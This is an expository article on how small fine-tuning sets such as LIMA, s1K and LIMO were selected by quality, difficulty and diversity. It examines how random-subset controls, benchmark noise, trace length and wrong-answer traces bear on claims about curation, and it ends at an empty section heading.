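# Ablations of example selection by quality, difficulty and diversity in small fine-tuning sets

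## What a comparison between chosen and random examples can show

Data selection for language models means picking a small set of training examples from a much larger collection. It drew wide attention after several groups reported strong models trained on about a thousand examples each. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned a raw language model into a general assistant with 1,000 prompts and responses. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 examples to train a model for hard reasoning problems, mainly mathematics, and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 for the same purpose. All three groups attributed much of the result to careful selection.

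Testing whether choosing the examples helped requires a control. The curated subset contains examples chosen from a large collection, the pool, and the control is a random subset of the same size drawn from the same pool. If a model trained on the random subset scores about as well as one trained on the curated subset, the choice of examples did little, even if both scores are high. This comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient and measures the effect.

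### From pretraining to reasoning traces

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting each next token in a very large body of text. The company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently respond to questions with answers.

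Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of prompts and desired responses. It adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to each token of the response. It does not check whether the response is correct, so the model learns to reproduce whatever responses it is given. Zhou and colleagues' training set contained about 750,000 tokens, roughly one twenty-millionth of the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3, a different and later model mentioned here only to give a sense of scale.

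For mathematics, the response usually includes a reasoning trace, the written working that precedes the final answer. Traces from recent models run to hundreds or thousands of tokens and include false starts. In one that DeepSeek published, the model squares both sides of an equation, continues for several lines, then writes "Wait" and goes back over its steps. DeepSeek produced this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers.

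Few people write out their thinking at that length, so a group that wants such traces normally has a stronger model, called the teacher, produce them. Training another model on the teacher's outputs is called distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for every question in their pool. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate the traces they had selected. The starting model, against which any improvement is measured, is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before this fine-tuning.

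### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain why so few examples could be enough. According to this hypothesis, "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (training a model to behave like a helpful assistant) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that, if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Their 1,000 examples did produce a fairly good assistant by the standards of 2023, and they took this as strong support for the hypothesis.

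The s1 and LIMO groups extended the inference from response style to reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model sees a great deal of reasoning in its trillions of pretraining tokens, so the ability is "already present" and fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues argue that a few well-made demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has covered the domain thoroughly, and that the number needed depends more on the model's knowledge and the demonstrations themselves than on the difficulty of the task. Bringing out an ability that a model already has is usually called elicitation. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes elicitation as the dominant view of what supervised fine-tuning does, and gives the success of fine-tuning on about a thousand examples as one of the observations behind that view.

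If a thousand examples sufficed, we can conclude that the ability was already there only by assuming that those examples could not have taught it. This assumption is hard to doubt for factual knowledge, since the contents of a chemistry degree would not fit into 750,000 tokens. It is much less certain for a habit such as checking one's work and abandoning a failed approach, which is short to describe and may appear many thousands of times in a thousand long traces. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether such a habit counts as a "capability" or as a "format".

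In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) mainly object to this vagueness. They point out that critics took the hypothesis to predict that scores would stop improving after very little fine-tuning, found that scores on many tasks keep improving, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also reports evidence that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on chat models implied.

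As a repair, Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure the length of a program. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one given a pretrained model. A fine-tuning script together with its training data is one such program, so a small dataset that works puts an upper limit on the task's complexity given that model. In the experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But models straight from pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes before their scores levelled off, and further training after pretraining cut that length by several orders of magnitude. On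 this account, whether an ability is "already there" is a matter of degree, and depends a good deal on which version of a model one starts from.

Both versions of the hypothesis concern how many examples a model needs, and neither requires those examples to be specially chosen. If pretraining has supplied the ability, one might expect any thousand competent examples to bring it out, so a random subset should perform nearly as well as a curated one. A large gap would fit Ye and colleagues' view that the demonstrations have to be exactly right, but it would fit equally well if the curated examples had taught the model something new. Comparing curated examples with random ones therefore directly tests whether curation deserves the credit it is given, but tests the hypothesis only indirectly.

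### Selection gain, pool effect and size effect

Write score(curated, n, P) for the benchmark score after training on n chosen examples from pool P, and score(random, n, P) for the score after training on n examples that chance picked from the same pool. Then

selection gain = score(curated, n, P) − score(random, n, P)

pool effect = score(random, n, P) − score(starting model)

size effect = score(all of P) − score(random, n, P)

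The total improvement over the starting model is the sum of the selection gain and the pool effect, and papers tend to report this total in their abstracts. The pool effect is the improvement from training on n random examples. It includes the effects of the subject matter, the teacher's traces, the answer format, and further training itself.

A hypothetical case shows how unequally the steps in building a dataset can contribute to the result. A team collects 200,000 problems from the web, with whatever solutions came with them. It discards the broken and trivially easy problems, has a strong teacher write new traces for the remaining 50,000, and then picks 1,000 of these for difficulty and variety.

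| Training data | Invented score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30 |
| 1,000 at random from the 200,000 raw problems, original solutions | 42 |
| 1,000 at random from the 50,000 filtered problems, teacher's traces | 52 |
| The curated 1,000 | 56 |
| All 50,000 filtered problems | 58 |

The team can truthfully report that a thousand carefully chosen examples raised the model's score from 30 to 56. Measured against the filtered pool, though, 22 of those 26 points are pool effect and 4 are selection gain. A reader who saw only the first and fourth rows would credit the final choice with more than six times what it contributed. The size effect is 6 points. A paper arguing that less is more would naturally compare the full 50,000 with the curated set instead. That comparison would show a difference of 2 points, because the selection gain offsets part of the size effect.

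Now suppose the team had drawn its random control from the raw collection. The curated set and its score stay the same, but the selection gain becomes 14 points, 10 of which come from the filtering and the new traces, and the pool effect becomes 12. The table would label the control "random" in either case. That label means little unless readers know which pool the examples came from and how it had been processed, because a random draw from a filtered pool reflects all the filtering.

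Random controls differ in how much filtering comes before the draw. To test response quality, Zhou and colleagues sampled from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with no quality or style filters. Muennighoff and colleagues drew their random thousand after choosing source datasets for quality and difficulty and after Gemini had written the traces, so the draw skipped only the later filters for difficulty and diversity. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and filtered them using several models' attempts. Comparing their curated set with a random 817 from the original pool would be a very different test from comparing it with a random 817 from the problems that remained late in the filtering.

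Recent selection papers control the rest of the design more carefully. *DeGMatch* (2026) defines its random baseline as a uniform sample from the candidate pool and trains every subset from the same initial model with the same recipe. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) varies only the selected examples between methods and keeps even the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) fixed. With those controls, a difference in results between two subsets of equal size can come only from the examples. It could still come from a property nobody meant to select for, such as length, because subsets with the same number of examples can contain different numbers of tokens.

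The size effect is harder to isolate. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* warns that because its recipe passes over the data once, a larger set also means more parameter updates. At its batch size of 64, a thousand examples give about 16 updates and 50,000 give about 780. If the larger set wins, the longer training may explain part of the gain. Zhou and colleagues tested size on filtered Stack Exchange data and saw no improvement in rated response quality over a 16-fold increase, which is a large part of why they argue that quantity alone does not help.

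### The benchmarks and their noise

Most of the reasoning experiments report the same few tests.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students with 30 questions in a year's pair of papers, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, picked uniformly at random from the test portion of the 12,500-problem MATH dataset, which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, spans seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
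- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.
- Pass@1 is the percentage of questions a model gets right in a single attempt, often averaged over many attempts to steady the figure.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH500 in January 2025. When good models already score above 90% on a test, as on MATH500, better example selection has little room to raise the score. AIME leaves more room, but each question is worth 3.3 points, so the hypothetical 4-point gain from selection would amount to about one extra problem solved.

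In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine already-trained models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. They found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with scores on AIME and another small test varying most, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. A difference of a few AIME points between a curated and a random subset, based on one run for each, is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Scores on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond vary less because those tests have more questions.

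Two further hazards listed in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) affect the pool effect more than the selection gain. Some AIME 2024 problems were in the tested models' pretraining data, and even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. An improvement over a Qwen starting model may therefore have little to do with what the training examples contain. A random subset helps because a boost that comes from almost any training should raise the scores for the chosen and random subsets equally, and so cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

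Averaging over repeated answers does not reduce the variation that comes from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times, changing only the training seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that reliably detecting a gap of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per arm, and a gap of 3.2 points about 40. By the same formula, the hypothetical 4-point gain would take 26 runs per arm. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and other models and recipes may well vary less. The random arm also varies with the examples drawn from the pool, and a single unlucky draw of a thousand can make any curated set look good by comparison.

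## How the thousand-example sets were built

The three projects built sets of almost the same size in very different ways. Zhou and colleagues relied on the votes of website users and on their own writing. Muennighoff's and Ye's groups relied mostly on model-assisted filtering, in which other models attempt, grade, classify or score the candidates before anyone picks a final set. All three groups say they selected for quality, but Zhou's group judged it by upvotes and a suitable tone, Muennighoff's by clean formatting, and Ye's partly by how often a trace contains words like "perhaps".

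### LIMA: votes, style rules and the researchers' own writing

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that differ widely and responses that all sound like one helpful assistant. They took 750 of their 1,000 examples from community websites, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. They edited some of those 50 to match the style of the examples they had written.

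| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Zhou and colleagues used their most elaborate procedure for Stack Exchange, a network of 179 sites, each on one topic, where users vote answers up or down. They dropped five niche sites and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else, such as cooking and travel. Sampling in proportion to site size would have favoured programming, the most popular topic, so they sampled sites at a "temperature" of 3. In the usual form of this method, the chance of drawing from a site that holds a share p of the material is proportional to p^(1/3), so a site a thousand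 times larger than another is drawn only ten times as often.

Within each site they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone, and then the top answer to each, provided its score was at least 10. Automatic rules removed any answer that

- ran to fewer than 1,200 characters or more than 4,096,
- used the first person ("I", "my"), or
- referred to other answers or to the site itself ("as mentioned", "stack exchange").

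They also removed links, images and most of the formatting code, but kept code blocks and lists. Only the vote threshold has much to do with whether an answer is right, since the other conditions concern form. A correct answer is excluded if it is two sentences long or begins with "I think". Zhou and colleagues later compare filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange data as a test of quality, but this comparison varies votes, length and tone at once.

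LIMA used simpler selection methods for the other community sources. For wikiHow, a site with more than 240,000 how-to articles, it picked one of 19 categories and then an article within it, using the title as the prompt and the article as the response. It changed the opening "This article..." to "The following answer...". On Reddit, witty replies often get more votes than informative ones, so LIMA did not rely on votes alone and picked 150 pieces of creative writing by hand from the most upvoted posts.

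Based on the averages in the table, wikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples but just over half of the response tokens. Training cut off texts at 2,048 tokens, so the longest articles lost their endings. Zhou and colleagues also use wikiHow in a later experiment to represent prompts with little variety, because every title is a "how to" question. The set therefore looks much more varied when counted by examples than by tokens.

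The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves, basing the prompts on their own interests or those of their friends. They answered in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format helped. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers answered these with partial or full refusals and an explanation. They also chose 50 text-generation tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, from Super-Natural Instructions and took one random example of each.

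The researchers also used human judgement after collecting the examples, to choose which saved version of the model (a checkpoint) to keep from 15 epochs, or passes over the whole set. Checkpoints are usually chosen by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not trained on. But on held-out Stack Exchange answers, perplexity got worse as training continued, while GPT-3.5 rated the model's responses as better. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs by looking at responses to 50 development prompts.

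The same group of authors wrote those 50 prompts and the 200 training prompts. A separate group wrote most of the test prompts, but according to a footnote, the two groups had "significant contact" beforehand and ended up with some shared assumptions. The development prompts also shaped the data. An early model often failed on requests that specify the structure of an answer, such as a summary in bullet points, so the researchers added six examples with formatting constraints. Elsewhere they describe the same experiment as removing examples from the dataset, which suggests that the six are part of the final thousand. The set is therefore partly a response to observed failures, which a random sample from Stack Exchange could not be.

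### s1K: from 59,029 questions to 1,000

Muennighoff and colleagues named their thousand examples s1K. Their procedure is the easiest of the three to follow in numbers.

| Stage | Questions left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from 16 sources, with traces by Gemini | 59,029 | – |
| Drop requests to Gemini that failed | 54,116 | 4,913 |
| Drop questions with formatting faults | 51,581 | 2,535 |
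| Drop questions that either of two Qwen models solved | 24,496 | 27,085 |
| Final set, including 384 chosen by source | 1,000 | – |

Some selection happened before the first row. The group looked for datasets that were well made, hard and varied in subject, read samples from each, and ignored those with problems such as poor formatting. NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems from the web, supplied 30,660 questions, a little over half of the resulting pool. Some of the rest came from science olympiads, standardised tests such as the American law-school admission test, and two small sets that the group assembled itself. One contains 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics, and the other contains 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms ask in interviews.

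The next two steps, which Muennighoff and colleagues count as quality filtering, removed only 7,448 questions, about 13% of the pool. Two-thirds of those were dropped simply because a request to Google's service had returned an error. The other step, a formatting check, looked for text patterns that signal a damaged question, such as a reference to a missing image, a diagram drawn in keyboard characters, or inconsistent numbering. Neither step assessed the quality of Gemini's reasoning.

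The difficulty filter removed far more questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each attempted every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts against a reference solution. The filter dropped any question that either model answered correctly. Using two models lowers the risk that an easy question survives because one model made a mistake. Since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is also the starting model for fine-tuning, "difficult" here roughly means that the model gets the question wrong before training. The filter has no upper limit on difficulty, so it also keeps questions that both models fail because the reference solution is wrong or information is missing. The remaining questions therefore probably include a larger share of faulty ones than the pool they came from.

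For diversity, Claude assigned each question to a domain, using a classification of mathematical subjects extended to other sciences. Muennighoff and colleagues then repeated two steps until the set was full. They picked a domain at random, each with the same chance however many questions it held, and then picked one question within it, with a strong preference for long traces. If r is a question's position when the questions in its domain run from the longest trace to the shortest, then

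probability of picking the question ∝ 2^(−r).

On each draw, the longest remaining trace in a domain has about a one-in-two chance of being picked, and the chance halves for each next-longest trace. A draw therefore picks one of the five longest remaining traces about 97% of the time. This method filled some 616 places, or about 12 per domain if they were spread evenly over the 50 domains in the final set. An average domain would hold nearly 500 questions. Under those assumptions, the dozen picks from a domain would almost always come from its 20 longest traces.

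The step that ensures a variety of subjects also selects very strongly for long reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues justify this preference by assuming that harder problems take more thinking tokens. That is plausible on average, but the longest traces may also reflect reasoning that went wrong, and this step doesn't require Gemini's final answer to be correct.

The remaining 384 examples entered by another door. Muennighoff and colleagues considered a few sources good enough to need no further filtering, and took from them

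- all questions from past AIME papers and from GPQA that Gemini had answered correctly, and
- questions from the MATH dataset that Gemini had answered correctly in a trace of more than 5,600 tokens.

According to the main text, these 384 questions were chosen from the 51,581, before the difficulty filter. The pseudocode in the appendix instead starts from the 24,496 that had already passed the filter, so it is unclear whether the 384 also had to be questions that both Qwen models got wrong. They did not go through the draw by domain, and they are the only questions in s1K that needed a correct answer to be included.

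Muennighoff and colleagues also took their three main tests from the AIME, GPQA and MATH families. They removed questions that overlap with the test questions, so this is not leakage in the ordinary sense. But more than a third of the curated subset comes from sources they deliberately favoured, which resemble the tests in subject and answer format. A random thousand from the same pool would contain far fewer such questions, so some of any gain from selection could come from this resemblance rather than from the examples being better in general.

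### LIMO: two versions under one name

Ye and colleagues have published two LIMO datasets. The first, from February 2025, has 817 examples. In July 2025 they released a new set of 800 examples, along with a new model and a revised paper accepted at the language-modelling conference COLM. They list the two datasets and the two models separately in their code repository, but other researchers often write just "LIMO", so a score under that name may belong to either model.

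The first paper described the selection mostly in words. The process dropped problems that a small mathematical model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger reasoning models solved too often, and finally sampled from the rest to balance the mathematical domains. The paper gave neither the success threshold nor the balancing method. The revision replaced this description with a procedure that another group could at least roughly repeat, and it also changed the mix of teachers.

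Ye and colleagues begin the revised procedure with "tens of millions" of problems. The sources they name are NuminaMath (about 860,000 problems), DeepScaleR (about 40,000), AIME papers from before 2024, the MATH dataset, and Chinese exercises and exam papers from elementary school to university. The sources with known sizes add up to less than a million problems, so most of the pool must have come from the Chinese material, whose size they don't report, or from somewhere they don't mention. Nobody outside the group knows what was in the pool, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a random control from it.

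Ye and colleagues then filter the problems by difficulty in two steps. They first give Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model that writes short solutions, four attempts at each problem and discard any problem it solves. They do not report how many remain. Next, they have DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much stronger Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, attempt each remaining problem 32 times. They keep only the problems it solves one, two or three times, a measured success rate between 3% and 9%. This leaves 2,125 problems, which they call LIMO-Pool. They also check for word sequences shared with their test sets and find none.

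The lower limit, which the s1K filter lacks, helps remove problems with wrong reference answers. The model will usually have no successes in 32 attempts at such a problem, so the limit excludes it along with the problems that really are too hard for the model. The upper limit is less precise. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time still has about a 9% chance of scoring between one and three in 32 attempts, so with such a large pool, a fair number of moderately hard problems could pass by chance.

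Ye and colleagues then had three teacher models write several solutions to each problem: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B (a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen), and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model from the previous step. The researchers read these solutions together and agreed on four features of a good one. To score the features automatically, they replaced each with something a program can count.

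| Feature | What the program counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborated reasoning | Length of the solution | 30% |
| Self-verification | Words such as "check" and "verify" | 20% |
| Exploratory approach | Words such as "perhaps" and "might" | 25% |
| Adaptive granularity | Words such as "therefore" and "since" | 25% |

A long trace earns points for its length in the first row, but it doesn't earn more merely by having room for more keywords, because word counts are relative to the length of the text. Ye and colleagues do not explain how they put length and word frequencies on a common scale. This leaves the real influence of each somewhat uncertain, because a feature that hardly varies between traces has very little effect on the ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

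All four are counts of surface features. A trace scores the same whether it carries out a check or only mentions one. The counts could still be a good proxy if teachers mostly write "verify" when they are verifying something, but the score alone cannot distinguish a well-reasoned trace from a long one that uses the right words. The frequency of "therefore" is an especially weak measure of "adaptive granularity", which is supposed to mean giving more detail where a problem is harder.

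The scoring rule also doesn't check whether a solution is correct. Ye and colleagues probably discarded wrong answers before scoring, since their introduction lists solution accuracy among their filtering criteria and they call the solutions "filtered" before scoring begins. They would have needed to, because LIMO-Pool was built only from problems that one of the three teachers had failed at least 29 times out of 32.

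In the last step, the group kept the highest-scoring trace for each of the 2,125 problems, ranked the problems by that score, and took the top 800. The same score therefore determines which trace represents a problem and whether the problem stays in the set. A problem is dropped when none of its solutions is long enough and tentative enough in its wording; the question itself is not scored. This step keeps 38% of the candidates, whereas the two difficulty filters had already removed more than 99.9% of the original pool. Comparing the final set with a random 800 from LIMO-Pool would therefore test only the scoring rule.

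The introduction to the revised paper lists one more stage, "knowledge point diversification", meant to ensure broad coverage of mathematical topics. The written procedure has no such step. It uses the success counts to pick the 2,125 problems and the scores to pick the top 800, and never sorts by topic. Ye and colleagues say they considered problems that invite different ways of solving them, but they give no rule for this, and it would not guarantee coverage of topics. The phrase may be left over from the first version, which did describe balancing across domains. Whatever variety the 800 examples have comes from the breadth of the sources and the use of three teachers, so the set's performance is not evidence that selecting for diversity helps.

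### The same property under different names

All three procedures use length as a proxy for something else. Zhou and colleagues require Stack Exchange answers to have at least 1,200 characters, as part of matching an assistant's style. Muennighoff and colleagues treat a long trace as a sign of a difficult question, and Ye and colleagues treat it as a sign of good reasoning. If "difficulty" helped in one project and "quality" in another, both results could therefore reflect the same effect of length. The table groups the steps by what they do and gives length its own row.

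| | LIMA | s1K | LIMO, 800-example version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Stack Exchange score of at least 10; rules on tone; Reddit posts picked by hand; 200 answers by the researchers | Inspection of source datasets; removal of failed requests and damaged questions; 384 examples from trusted sources with correct answers | Keyword frequencies, 70% of the score; accuracy named as a filter, but without a stated rule |
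| Difficulty | No step | Removal of questions that either Qwen model solved | No success in 4 attempts by a 7B model; 1 to 3 successes in 32 by a 32B reasoning model |
| Diversity | Sampling across 174 Stack Exchange sites and 19 wikiHow categories; 50 different language tasks | Equal chance for each domain in the draw; 50 domains in the final set | Named in the introduction; no step in the written procedure |
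| Length | 1,200 to 4,096 characters for Stack Exchange answers | Strong preference for long traces within each domain; more than 5,600 tokens for the MATH questions chosen by source | 30% of the score |

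## Selecting responses by quality

The quality of a response can mean at least four different things.

- Clean format: the text is complete and undamaged, and the final answer appears where a reader or a grading program looks for it.
- Correctness: the final answer matches the reference answer.
- Style: the tone, length and layout suit an assistant.
- Structure: the steps of a reasoning trace follow from one another, and the trace shows someone working towards an answer, with checks and abandoned attempts.

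A response can have some of these properties without the others. A textbook solution is usually clean and correct, but it doesn't show how its author found the answer. A reasoning model's trace may explore a problem sensibly but end in a wrong answer because of one arithmetic error. If an experiment finds a benefit from "quality", we need to know which property it changed before we can make much use of the result.

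Format alone can change a score considerably. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, and its score on Greek mathematics questions fell from 92.9% to 83.3%. The fine-tuned model left out the requested answer line on 18% of those questions. Among responses that included the line, the two models scored 96.0% and 95.8%. This comparison may exclude some of the harder questions, but most of the drop seems to be due to format. A curated subset whose responses all end the same way could therefore beat a random subset without containing better reasoning.

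### LIMA's filtered and unfiltered answers

Zhou and colleagues tested response quality on LLaMA 7B rather than the 65-billion-parameter model behind their main results. They trained one copy on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their quality and style filters, and another on 2,000 answers sampled without those filters. They used 2,000 examples because they had found the small model less stable with only 1,000. Each trained model wrote five responses to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5 graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher on average, a difference the group calls significant.

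The filters also removed answers under 1,200 characters, so the unfiltered sample presumably contained many more short ones, and a model trained on short answers tends to write short answers itself. A grader judging helpfulness may well prefer the fuller of two responses even when both are correct. The half-point difference could come from votes, length, tone or a mix of these, and nobody checked whether the answers in either set were correct.

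Another training set of 2,000 answers that had few votes but still obeyed the rules on length and tone would have helped to separate these explanations. If a model trained on those answers had matched the model trained on the filtered set, the votes would have contributed nothing.

The choice of grader adds some doubt, because the ablation used GPT-3.5 to grade single responses. In their main evaluation, Zhou and colleagues found that the stronger GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the humans agreed with one another, but that check involved choosing the better of two responses. The reported confidence interval reflects variation between graded responses, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the group trained the same model again.

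### Five levels of reasoning on the same problems

Ye and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in the first version of their LIMO paper, because they kept the problems fixed. They picked 500 LIMO problems that had solutions from humans and from models of differing ability. They sorted the solutions into five levels by quality of reasoning, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each level separately. Scores fell with each drop in quality level, and the gap between the top and bottom levels was about 15 points on AIME 2024 and about 12 on MATH500.

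The paper also reports how long the trained models' own responses were.

| Level | Solutions used for training | Average tokens in the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent organisation, clear steps, thorough self-checking | 5,290 |
| 4 | Well structured, slightly less rigorous checking | 4,727 |
| 3 | Decent organisation, some crucial leaps unexplained | 4,956 |
| 2 | Abbreviated reasoning with little explanation | 445 |
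| 1 | A list of basic steps, rarely any checking | 230 |

Output length hardly changes among the top three levels, then drops by a factor of about 11 between levels 3 and 2. Models trained this way imitate the length of their training examples, so the lengths of the training solutions must have differed in much the same way. "Wait" and "perhaps" are prominent in the output at levels 3 and 4 but missing from the lists of most frequent words for levels 1 and 2, which include "triangle" and "number". The 15-point gap is therefore between short write-ups and long exploratory traces, as well as between two grades of quality.

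The source of the solutions probably changed at the same point. The solutions came from human experts, AI specialists, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and some of its variants. Ye and colleagues say they classified solutions by their reasoning, not their source, but they don't report which sources produced the solutions at each level. The reasoning models very likely wrote most of the solutions in the top three levels, because people and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rarely write 5,000 tokens of working.

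*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written traces with wrong final answers can improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct human-written solutions. It suggests that this is because model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would produce, and because many traces with wrong answers still contain valid steps.

Some of the gap may also exist because the lowest-quality solutions made the model worse. *LIMOPro* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that before any of this training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote an average of 954 tokens per AIME question and 737 per question from another mathematics competition. The models trained on levels 1 and 2 wrote less than that, although the two papers may have averaged over different questions. If terse solutions taught the model to reason less than it already did, the 15-point difference between the top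 and bottom levels overstates the benefit of the best traces.

Correctness probably didn't vary much between levels, because the group had already filtered the model-written responses by their final answers. The comparison between levels 3 and 5 is the most informative about organisation and checking, since responses at those levels are about the same length. The reported 15 and 12 points come from the much less controlled comparison between levels 1 and 5.

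### Training on wrong answers

Checking final answers is the most common quality filter for reasoning data, but most of s1K was selected without it. Muennighoff and colleagues' grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in s1K. If the accepted answers include all 384 examples from favoured sources, whose answers had to be correct, the grader accepted only about a quarter of the other 616. Some rejected answers may be correct and the reference solution faulty, but a model trained on s1K certainly imitated a lot of failed reasoning.

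Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, measured the effect of such failures. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and separately on about the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers. Over four mathematics tests, the starting model averaged 54.2%, the model trained on correct traces 66.3%, and the one trained on wrong traces 63.1%. (The paper's results table gives the starting model's average as 56.7%, which does not match its four listed scores.) Training on wrong traces therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that training on correct traces did. Most of the 3.2-point gap between the two trained models came from AIME 2024, where they scored 40% and 30% for correct and wrong traces respectively, a difference of three questions out of 30.

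In a larger test, training on wrong traces caused an even smaller loss in accuracy. For *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They trained several Qwen models and a Llama model on one set or the other. On mathematics tests, models trained only on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and kept 94.7% of the gain over the starting model. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups' average scores were within about a point of each other. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.9% after training on wrong traces and 37.3% after training on correct ones.

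Yu and colleagues tested whether these models had learned the wrong answers they were shown by evaluating two of them on the problems used in training. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 21.5 points from wrong traces and 23.3 from correct ones, so it had evidently learned a way of working without memorising the final answer in each trace. In another experiment, they trained models only on problems those models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and scores on other tests still rose. New facts about particular problems can hardly explain that gain.

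Neither study fully isolates the effect of correctness. In Yu's experiment, problems that the teacher usually failed supplied mostly wrong traces and easy problems supplied mostly correct ones, so the wrong set leaned towards harder problems. It was also 16% larger. Either difference could hide some of the harm from training on wrong answers. Li's group used equal numbers of correct and wrong traces but does not say whether both sets used the same problems. A stricter design would take one correct and one wrong trace for every problem.

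The same confounding affects results that favour including wrong answers. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 collected traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. Training on the full set gave the higher score on both AIME 2025 (50.0% against 43.3%) and a competition run by Harvard and MIT students (53.3% against 33.3%). But the full set had more than twice as many examples, and the correctness filter had mainly removed long traces on difficult problems. An unfiltered set may do better because it keeps those problems, even if the wrong answers themselves don't help.

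Wrong traces are more clearly useful when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues added five wrong traces for each of 512 correct ones, which raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The additions also multiplied the amount of training by six, so the experiment supports keeping wrong traces when discarding them would leave a much smaller dataset, but it doesn't support choosing them over correct traces.

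Kirouane and Petrocheilos take the traditional position and discard every trace with a wrong answer, arguing that "a wrong trace teaches wrong reasoning". Benchmark accuracy gives this view little support, but benchmarks score only the final answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared the individual reasoning steps of a medical model before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the original model's judged steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the distilled model's. The audit didn't compare correct with incorrect training traces, but it shows that reasoning can get worse while the answers stay right. Anyone who plans to read a model's reasoning therefore has more reason to filter for correctness than they would based on benchmark accuracy alone.

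### Scrambling the steps

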